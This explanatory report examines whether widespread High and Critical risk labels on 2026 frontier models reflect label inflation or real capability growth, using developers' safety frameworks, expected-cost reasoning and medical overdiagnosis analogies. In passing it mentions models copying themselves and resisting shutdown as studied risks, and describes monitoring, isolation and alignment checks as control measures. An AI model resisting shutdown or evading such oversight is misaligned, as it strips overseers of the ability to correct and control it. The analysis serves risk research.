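# Do near-universal high-risk labels on AI models reflect inflation or real capability growth?

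## What do the high-risk labels on AI models mean, and which models carry them?

Several AI developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or speeding up AI research. They publish the results as risk tiers. The tier a developer assigns a model in each domain is the model's label, or designation. Labels matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A high label obliges the developer to add protections, which take work to build and get in the way of some legitimate users.

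By December 2026 the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic all carried an elevated label in at least one domain. The labels may have become too easy to get, because the developers defined the tiers badly or are overcautious, or the models may really be able to do what the tiers describe. In a few places the labels may be too low. Judging between these explanations requires the tier definitions, because names such as "High" and "Critical" mean little on their own.

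### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists the kinds of harm the developer worries about, describes the capabilities that would make each harm more likely, and commits the developer to protections once a model has those capabilities. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which it says was well before any model approached the framework's thresholds. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each developer sets its own thresholds and decides its own labels, though outside groups also test some models before release.

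The companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and Anthropic's for the reports OpenAI prepares on capabilities and safeguards. Agreement between two developers' labels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent judgements would be.

OpenAI tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to accelerate AI research. It tracks a domain only if the domain could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be measurable, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. OpenAI also studies nuclear weapons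 risks and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, but it has no tiers for them, so the absence of a label doesn't show that a model is safe in those areas.

A capability threshold is the written description of what a model must be able to do to belong to a tier within a domain. OpenAI's two elevated tiers are High, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical, for abilities that create a kind of threat with no real precedent.

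A threshold is defined in words, and test scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed it. Developers can't ask a group of novices to build a real bioweapon and count the successes, so they use proxies, such as questions about why a lab procedure failed. They then choose a score, called the indicative threshold, that they treat as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends what safeguards the model needs, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

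This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a long series reviewing developers' safety documents, describes Anthropic's close calls as ultimately a matter of "vibes": the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers are a bit higher than for the last model, and someone decides whether that is enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions come out well, but wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed the answer.

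### The wording of the thresholds

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Counterfactual assistance is help that the person would not have had anyway, and OpenAI measures it against unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

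Because that date is fixed, a new model only has to offer more than what existed before modern chatbots, even if it offers no more than last year's models or a 2026 search engine. If one model truly crosses the threshold, every equally capable model crosses it too, and so does each stronger successor. This wording would therefore produce a run of High labels across the frontier even if nobody had lowered their standards.

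A model reaches the Critical threshold for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class, which includes anthrax and smallpox. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to lab equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, it concentrates on biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemistry as well. The chemical half of a "Biological and Chemical" label therefore depends mostly on biological test results.

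In cybersecurity, High means that a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. The threshold for Critical is much higher. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

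OpenAI's public description of this tier is less strict than its formal definition. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, describes the tier as covering a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". It omits the requirements that the exploits cover every severity level and that the systems be critical. A model could therefore meet the public description but not the formal definition, so labels should be judged against the formal definition.

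OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement describe effects inside the company. A model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a superhuman research agent. The other would be a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (perhaps four weeks), with that pace kept up for several months. Outsiders cannot check much of this from public benchmarks because it depends on how OpenAI's staff work.

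This domain is also newer than the other two. Until April 2025, OpenAI had a single "model autonomy" category that combined self-improvement with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself. Earlier labels therefore do not correspond exactly to the current tiers.

Anthropic's best-known label, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), refers to a set of protections that Anthropic applies when a model has reached a capability threshold or may have done so. Under the policy in force in May 2025, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In 2026 Anthropic names the thresholds themselves, with CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Both names appear in Anthropic's *System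 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the models' safety tests.

In biology, CB-1 roughly corresponds to OpenAI's High tier and CB-2 to Critical. The correspondence doesn't hold in other areas. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research, but the card for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter, outside the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations. This makes Anthropic's cyber findings hard to compare with OpenAI's tiers.

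Google DeepMind's term is critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to contain it. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches this level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low or medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Despite the shared word "critical", that level is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

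### What a label triggers

When OpenAI labels a model High in biology, it must secure the model to a set standard and have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For a model labelled High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must do the same and also have safeguards against misalignment, which here means harmful behaviour that no user asked for, before large-scale use inside the company. A High label in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls, though OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further step for any model with an elevated label.

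OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. OpenAI gave all three the High label in biology and cybersecurity but tailored the safeguards to each. Classifiers monitor Sol and Terra as they work and can stop an answer partway through. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledged that this affects some harmless users, and gave affected users a button to retry the request on a weaker model.

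In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out a standard for Critical models, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had one. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at that level, its measures included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. It also monitored everything the model did internally, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment check before staff could use a model.

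The measures for AI self-improvement look weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the two models OpenAI released in November, that the company increased monitoring and alignment checks for the model labeled High in that domain. Mowshowitz grants that these steps are "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough if it mattered most.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for it through verification programmes for life sciences or cybersecurity work.

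A high-risk label is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a released product is. The label is based on the underlying model's abilities, and safeguards are meant to keep most users from accessing the most dangerous ones.

### Reached, treated as, or not ruled out

A developer can label two models High while believing quite different things about them. It makes the strongest claim with a demonstrated label, which means it has concluded from positive evidence that the model reached the threshold. For example, OpenAI determined in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra "reaches the Critical level" in cybersecurity, after the model had built working exploits against a browser and an operating system, among other results.

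A developer can also say that it is treating a model as though it had reached the threshold, as OpenAI did with all three GPT-5.6 models. The company then commits to the safeguards without saying whether it believes the model has reached the threshold.

The weakest claim is that the tests could not show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. A label that a developer gives for this reason is precautionary. Many "treated as" labels are also precautionary, but the reader has to check the stated reason to be sure.

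Developers use precautionary labels because tests can confirm a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule one out. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or some extra training. OpenAI makes this point in the Astra card, where it describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that waited for proof would sometimes discover the ability only after releasing the model.

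Astra's cybersecurity label moved from the weakest claim to the strongest within weeks. The label was a precaution at the time of the August announcement, after which OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran more tests. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that OpenAI by then believed the model met the threshold.

The same model's biology label is less clear. OpenAI's summary of its findings uses the same verb, in one sentence, for Astra's High rating in biology and its Critical rating in cybersecurity. Later, OpenAI says it is "treating Astra as High". After reviewing the test results, it concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", and adds that lab studies of how much the model helps real people may still change that conclusion. The summary alone therefore makes the High label look like a firmer finding than it is.

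The same doubt applies to the newest models. In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the High threshold in biology. But by Mowshowitz's reading, results on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly since the previous model. If that is right, OpenAI's confident wording is not based on stronger scores on those tests, and the label may well be as precautionary as the last one.

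Statements that a model is below a threshold also differ in strength. OpenAI says without qualification that GPT-6 Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement. It was more guarded about the Critical tier in biology. Astra fell short on all four tests now in use, and OpenAI concluded that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". Anthropic judged that its September models have CB-1 capabilities and fall short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

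### How the first labels arrived

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. A month later Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. On July 17, 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records the decision to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology.

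By July 2026, the whole GPT-5.6 family was rated High in both cybersecurity and biology. GPT-6 Astra received the first Critical label, for cybersecurity, on September 1, 2026. On November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released OpenAI model rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI itself limits that claim to released models, so an earlier internal model could have reached the same level.

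OpenAI went from "not yet" to an elevated label in all three domains in nineteen months. Either rapidly improving models or a greater willingness at the company to apply the "High" label could explain such a fast change.

### The labels in December 2026

OpenAI's current labels come from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the decision word for word. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same tiers the day after release. Earlier models from the second half of 2026 are useful for comparison.

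| Developer | Model | Domain | Tier | Wording | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Cybersecurity | Critical | "meet the Critical threshold" | November 17 | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Biology and chemistry | High | "meet" the "High threshold" | November 17 | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | "meets the High threshold" | November 17 | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
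| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | Below High | "does not reach the High threshold" | November 17 | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biology and chemistry | Below CB-2 | CB-2 not triggered (Mowshowitz's paraphrase) | November | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Below threshold | Threshold not triggered (Mowshowitz's paraphrase) | November | Mowshowitz |
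| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | "reaches the Critical level" | September 3 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High | "precautionarily treated as High" | September 3 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High | "does not reach our High threshold" | September 3 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1, below CB-2 | short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty" | September 1 | Anthropic |
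| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | High in both | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | July 9 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | AI self-improvement | Below High | "None of them reach our High threshold" | July 9 | OpenAI |

Whether high-risk labels are "near-universal" depends a lot on which tiers and domains are counted. All six of these OpenAI models are at High or above in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, so the labels are no longer reserved for the flagship. Three are at Critical, the top tier, in cybersecurity, but none is at that level in biology. Only one of the six has an elevated label in all three domains.

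Models still differ in whether they are rated High or Critical. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra at High after finding that they could discover software flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. No model has yet been rated Critical in biology. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve that rating, though he is not sure.

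Anthropic's elevated label for biology is CB-1. The company's September models had it, and since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are moderately more capable, it almost certainly still applies. Anthropic has not applied CB-2 to them or to Claude Opus 5.5, another of its 2026 models. Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision on the new models but objects to the decision on AI research. The day after the new models were released, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models, so the finding concerns the company more than any model in the table.

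Elevated labels are the norm in biology at both OpenAI and Anthropic and in cybersecurity at OpenAI, but they remain the exception in AI research. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers each decide whether to publish a tier and on what scale, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels are not evidence that theirs are high or low. A count across all these companies would also have to translate between the scales. Otherwise, a model at one of Google's critical capability levels could be counted as equivalent to a model that OpenAI calls Critical.

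## When would a high label count as inflated?

If the share of models with a high label rises from about a tenth to nine-tenths within a few years, the models may have become that much more capable, or developers may have begun giving the label to models that wouldn't have received it before. The share alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Label inflation is the part of the rise that comes from a looser labelling standard rather than more capable models.

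Evidence could in principle show inflation of this kind. If a developer assessed the same model twice, a year apart, with the same test results, and labeled it High only the second time, the developer's standard would have loosened. If it gave the same label both times, a rise in the number of High labels would have to have another cause. Nobody can run this experiment exactly, but a critic still has to show that developers now treat models differently from equally capable earlier ones, not just that almost every new model has a label.

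### Three complaints about high labels

People who call the labels inflated may mean that a model below the threshold got the label anyway, which is a false positive. They may mean that developers now apply the label on weaker evidence than they used to, which is drift. Or they may mean that the threshold is too low to mark serious danger, which is a problem of validity, and one that can exist even when the label is accurate.

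A false positive can be established by finding out what one model could do when it was labelled, but establishing drift requires comparing the evidence a developer required for the label at two different dates. For example, a developer might at first label a model high-risk only after seeing it carry out a whole attack, and later accept a high score on a set of practice exercises, without changing its written policy.

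*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It notes that several cybersecurity thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean. It also says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A company could therefore ask for less evidence this year than last year without breaking any written rule, though the report doesn't show that any company has done so.

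Validity concerns the threshold itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI looked at how developers set thresholds in the first safety frameworks. Developers seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Koessler and her co-authors warn that this can make thresholds too restrictive, because malicious people may not get access to the model or society may strengthen its defences in time.

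The thresholds the Forum collected in January 2026 also show how much the bar depends on which company sets it. Under Microsoft's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Critical tier requires a model to do far more, and without human guidance. The same model could be Critical under Microsoft's definition and only High under OpenAI's, even if both companies applied their definitions correctly. Retesting the model wouldn't settle whether Microsoft's bar is too low, because that is a question about validity.

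Koessler and her co-authors call it a false positive both when a threshold is accidentally too low and when someone wrongly judges that a model is above it. Separating the two is more useful here because better tests would correct a wrong judgment about a model, but a badly placed threshold has to be rewritten.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is clearly open to the validity complaint, since a model can meet it while adding little to what people could already do in 2026. But if the baseline moves, the total risk can rise a long way without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which developers compare each model only with its predecessor or with competitors' models, so each step looks small. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it produces a long run of High labels once one model has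 crossed it.

### Why a careful developer labels models that are probably safe

A developer rarely knows for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose it estimates the probability that the model has crossed as p. If it fails to label a dangerous model, the loss is C1, which covers the harm that might follow from releasing the model without strong safeguards. If it labels a model that hasn't crossed, the loss is C2, which covers the work of building safeguards and the inconvenience to harmless users.

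If the developer doesn't label the model, its expected cost is p × C1, the chance that the model has crossed times the cost of missing it. If the developer does label the model, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C2. Labelling is cheaper when

p × C1 > (1 − p) × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C2 / (C1 + C2).

If missing a dangerous model is as harmful as applying a needless label, the developer should label any model that has more likely than not crossed the threshold. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as harmful, the developer should label any model with more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of having crossed it.

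A ratio like that might come from a calculation such as this one, which uses invented figures. If a dangerous model released without safeguards has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost of missing such a model is $1 billion. If needless safeguards cost the developer and its users $20 million, the ratio is 50 to 1.

The same reasoning appears in other fields. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states the general principle that software sorting cases into classes should choose the class with the lowest expected loss, even if another class is more probable. Pauker and Kassirer proposed a version of this rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), though few doctors apply it in practice. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate it in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat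 a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. A doctor may therefore treat a patient who has a 20% chance of a deadly illness without having diagnosed it. Replacing B with C1 and H with C2 gives the labelling rule.

Pauker and Kassirer also described a middle range of probabilities, too high for a doctor to do nothing but too low to treat at once, in which it is better to run another test. Similarly, OpenAI applied GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity label as a precaution in August 2026, then confirmed it with further testing.

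The formula can go wrong if the threshold already includes the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent, because the same outcome then enters the calculation twice. Djulbegovic and his co-authors found this problem in medicine, for example when doctors define a disease as the recurrence of a blood clot and the treatment is meant to stop clots recurring. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold could cause the same problem, because a model crosses it only if its help is enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm already accounts for how likely an attack is. If the company then reduced C1 again because attacks are unlikely, it would count that likelihood twice and label too few models.

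Developers can also apply two safety margins to the same risk. Koessler and her co-authors recommend setting a stricter threshold to allow for uncertainty, with a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. Their example of a regulator's aversion to large accidents is the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If a company sets a low threshold for this reason and then gives a high label to any model with a 2% chance of crossing it, it has added a second margin, which critics could fairly call excessive.

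Actual frameworks may instead have too little safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' thresholds often lack the margins that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. If a threshold has no margin, a cautious decision rule may be the only allowance for error.

### Ten labels and two dangerous models

Suppose a developer has ten models, each with a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. With a cutoff of 2%, the developer labels all ten. It would label all ten as long as missing a dangerous model was more than four times as bad as applying a needless label, so the conclusion doesn't require a ratio near 50 to 1.

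On average, two of the ten models will have crossed the threshold. If each needless label causes one unit of harm and each missed model causes 50, then labelling all ten causes 8 units of expected harm, and labelling none causes 100. The developer hasn't misjudged any probability and has chosen the policy with far less expected harm, even though most of its labels are on models below the threshold.

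The actual number above the threshold could differ a lot from two. If the ten cases are independent, there is about an 11% chance that none of the models has crossed. But models in the same family share training methods and tests, so the cases may be closely linked. In the extreme case, where all ten depend on a single uncertain question such as how much help counts as "significant", there is an 80% chance that none has crossed and a 20% chance that all have. Later finding that none of the ten was dangerous would therefore show that the labels were unnecessary in hindsight, but not that the developer had been wrong to assign them.

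Whether these labels are inflated depends on how people read them. All ten are correct if "High" means that the developer couldn't safely assume the model was below the threshold, but about eight will mislead readers who take it to mean that the model crossed the threshold. The ambiguity is real because developers often apply such labels as a precaution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites 2025 documents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of developers warning that they couldn't rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities.

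A developer is partly responsible for how people read its labels. If it explains that a label is precautionary, readers who overlook the explanation have inflated the label themselves. But if it writes that a model "meets" a threshold when it believes there is only a 20% chance of that, it has overstated its finding, even though it may be right to add safeguards.

Developers could publish their confidence along with the label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for outside audits of AI companies, with each audit carrying one of four assurance levels so that readers know how far to trust its conclusions. A tier such as High has no such scale. Adding a probability would remove most of the confusion without changing the safeguards, although it's doubtful that developers can estimate these probabilities well enough for a figure like 20%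 to mean much.

### Splitting a rise in labels into two parts

Because of the cautious rule, many of the models labeled high at any one time can be below the threshold, but inflation is a change over time. Suppose an outsider knew which models were above the threshold in each of two years. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 10% | 60% |
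| Share of those that developers label | 90% | 100% |
| Models below the threshold | 90% | 40% |
| Share of those that developers label | 5% | 75% |
| **All models with the label** | **13.5%** | **90%** |

In year one, 10% of models are above the threshold and developers label 90% of them, which contributes 9 percentage points to the total. They also label 5% of the 90% of models below the threshold, which adds 4.5 points, so 13.5% of all models are labelled. In year two, models above the threshold contribute 60 points and those below contribute 30, for a total of 90%. The labelled share rises by 76.5 points, partly because more models are above the threshold and partly because developers label more readily.

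Demographers have a method for separating effects like these. A country's overall death rate can rise because people of each age are more likely to die, or because the population has grown older. Kitagawa showed in 1955 how to divide the difference between two overall death rates into those two parts (Paglino, 2026, *The groupwise decomposition*). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors and populations. Applied to labels, the method groups models by whether they are above or below the threshold, instead of people by age, and uses labelling rates in place of death rates.

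The effect of capability comes from changing the mix of models while holding the labelling standard still:

- With year one's standard and year two's models, developers would label 60% × 90% + 40% × 5% = 56%. That is 42.5 points more than in year one.
- With year two's standard and year one's models, they would label 10% × 100% + 90% × 75% = 77.5%. Moving from there to year two's models adds only 12.5 points.

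Better models make less difference under the looser standard because developers already label most weaker models high-risk. Capability accounts for 27.5 points of the rise, the average of 42.5 and 12.5.

The standard's effect is the change in the total when the models stay the same. With year one's models, the new standard raises the total from 13.5% to 77.5%, or 64 percentage points. With year two's models, it raises the total from 56% to 90%, or 34 points. The average effect is 49 points.

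The two contributions, 27.5 and 49 points, add up to the full rise of 76.5 because each is averaged over the two years. If both effects were measured from year one, they would add up to 106.5 points; from year two, they would add up to 46.5. Paglino proves that the averages always add up exactly to the total change when there are two contributions to separate.

In this example, the looser standard accounts for 49 points, nearly two-thirds of the rise. Of these, 3.5 points are an improvement, because developers went from labelling 90% of the models above the threshold to labelling all of them. The other 45.5 points come from labelling more of the models below it.

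The example also shows why the share of high labels that are wrong is a poor way to detect drift. In year one, 13.5% of models get a high label, and a third of those (4.5 points) are below the threshold. In year two, 90% get one, and a third of those (30 points) are again below it. The share is unchanged, even though a model below the threshold has become 15 times as likely to get a high label.

### Near misses and missing numbers

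A model just under the threshold is much harder to clear than one far below it, and dividing models into "above" and "below" hides this difference. Suppose the developers in the example had always given a high label to models that came close to the threshold, and never to models far below it. If 5% of the below-threshold models were close in year one and 75% were close in year two, every figure in the table would be the same, even though the policy towards near misses had not changed.

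If the calculation sorts models into three groups (above the threshold, close to it and far below it), changes in the standard account for only 3.5 points of the rise, and changes in the models account for the other 73. The 45.5 points that looked like inflation came from applying the same cautious rule to better models. A growing number of precautionary labels is therefore weak evidence of inflation. A fair comparison has to match models by capability, not just by which side of the threshold they are on.

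Tests that have become too easy can also increase the number of high labels. If models start to get nearly full marks on a test that once separated strong from weak, the developer loses a way to show that a model is below the threshold. The developer's estimate of p may go up for that reason alone, and more models will pass the 2% cutoff. The developer's rule and the true share of dangerous models are unchanged, so the remedy is a harder test.

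Outsiders can observe only the bottom row of the table, which is how many models have the label in each year, and only if developers publish their decisions. They can't directly observe how many models are really above the threshold, or what share of the models on each side of it get the label. Developers don't know these numbers either, since their tests give only indirect evidence of whether a model is above the threshold.

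Growth in capability and a change in the labelling standard can therefore produce the same totals, so the cause of a rise can't be identified from the totals alone. The share of labelled models would also be 90% in year two if every model had crossed the threshold and developers still labelled nine-tenths of such models, as they did in year one. Capability would then account for the whole rise. The rise would come entirely from the standard if only 10% of models were above the threshold, as before, and developers labelled all of those and about 89% of the rest.

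If a developer has good evidence that particular models crossed the threshold, those models set a minimum for the share above it, which narrows the range of possible shares a little. Estimating how many of the other models crossed it takes other evidence, such as older models' results on newer tests.

### Capability is only a proxy for risk

Even with all of these numbers, we would know what models can do but not how much harm to expect. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with older safety-critical industries, which define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these mainly capture whether harm is possible and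 often neglect outside conditions such as who the attackers are.

Risk can change while capability stays the same. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people use a model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. A hospital network that fixes its software becomes safer without any change to the model an attacker might have used against it. On this view, a developer can be right that its model crossed the capability threshold and still give the public a poor idea of the danger.

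The usual reply is that nobody can yet measure the risk itself reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. A company could also easily manipulate a direct estimate of risk, and would have a reason to if it needed a low number to release its model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds.

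The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes capability thresholds as a less direct measure of risk but an easier one to use. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, also recommends using capability as a stand-in for real-world risk. It suggests a scale like the UK AI Security Institute's, which ranks tasks by the expertise they require, from technical non-expert to nation-state attacker.

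The reply convincingly defends using capability to decide when to add safeguards, since a developer has to decide before release, when a model has no record of real-world use. But it depends on capability being easier to measure, and vague thresholds weaken that advantage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that risk thresholds should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. It makes sense to hold capability thresholds to the same standard, and a threshold that depends on an undefined word such as "significant" probably doesn't meet it.

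The reply also doesn't justify reading a High label as a measure of how much harm a model will cause. The absence of a catastrophe tells us very little about whether models can do what the thresholds describe, because safeguards may have prevented some of the harm and attackers may not have tried. Someone who argues that the labels must be inflated because no catastrophe has happened is really questioning whether the thresholds mark serious danger, which is a fair question.

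## How can relabelling be told from real change?

Researchers in medicine and education have had to explain why a label became much more common. Doctors in South Korea began diagnosing thyroid cancer many times more often, and teachers in American schools and colleges began giving higher grades. Researchers couldn't tell from the number of labels whether the patients and students had changed or the people judging them had, so they needed a second measurement that didn't depend on those judgements.

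### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993, but deaths from the disease stayed stable. If dangerous cancers had become 15 times as common, far more people should have died. In *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014), Ahn, Kim and Welch concluded that the problem was overdiagnosis, meaning that widespread screening was finding tumours that would never have harmed the patient.

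*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients from 1999, 2005 and 2008. Between 1999 and 2008, the rate of diagnosis rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the rise. The median tumour shrank from 18 mm to 8 mm. Tumours of 30 mm or more that doctors found because of symptoms did not become more common. We would expect this pattern if doctors were looking harder, because a large tumour that causes symptoms would probably have been found anyway.

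More than half of the rise came from tumours that had grown beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes. This sounds more serious and is harder to attribute to screening, but Park and colleagues think screening also finds slow-growing tumours of this kind.

*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares richer and poorer Koreans. By 2014, 26% of the richest fifth had recently had thyroid screening, against 12% of the poorest fifth. The richest also had many more thyroid cancer diagnoses, but the poorest had a slightly higher death rate. To check that this wasn't just the usual relationship between income and illness in Korea, Kang and colleagues also looked at lung cancer and stroke, which they assumed doctors were unlikely to overdiagnose. For both, richer people had fewer diagnoses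 and fewer deaths.

The diagnosis rate peaked at 115 per 100,000 in 2012 and fell to 63.5 by 2015. Most of the drop came in 2014 and 2015, when Korean doctors were publicly criticising screening. Deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year from 2006 to 2015.

Most of these diagnoses were correct by the ordinary medical definition of cancer, and doctors made more of them because they looked harder. Similarly, AI developers with better tools and prompts might find an ability that earlier tests would have missed in an equally capable model. High-risk labels would then become more common, and more accurate, even though neither the written threshold nor the models' capabilities had changed.

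In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) suggest that doctors may now be overlooking some dangerous cancers. They followed 434,228 patients, grouped by year of diagnosis. Each year, thyroid cancer killed 0.76 of every 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2013, compared with 2.70 of every 1,000 diagnosed in 2018. They also cite earlier research in which Korea's overall death rate from the disease rose from 1985 to 2004 and then fell, so "stable" is only a rough description.

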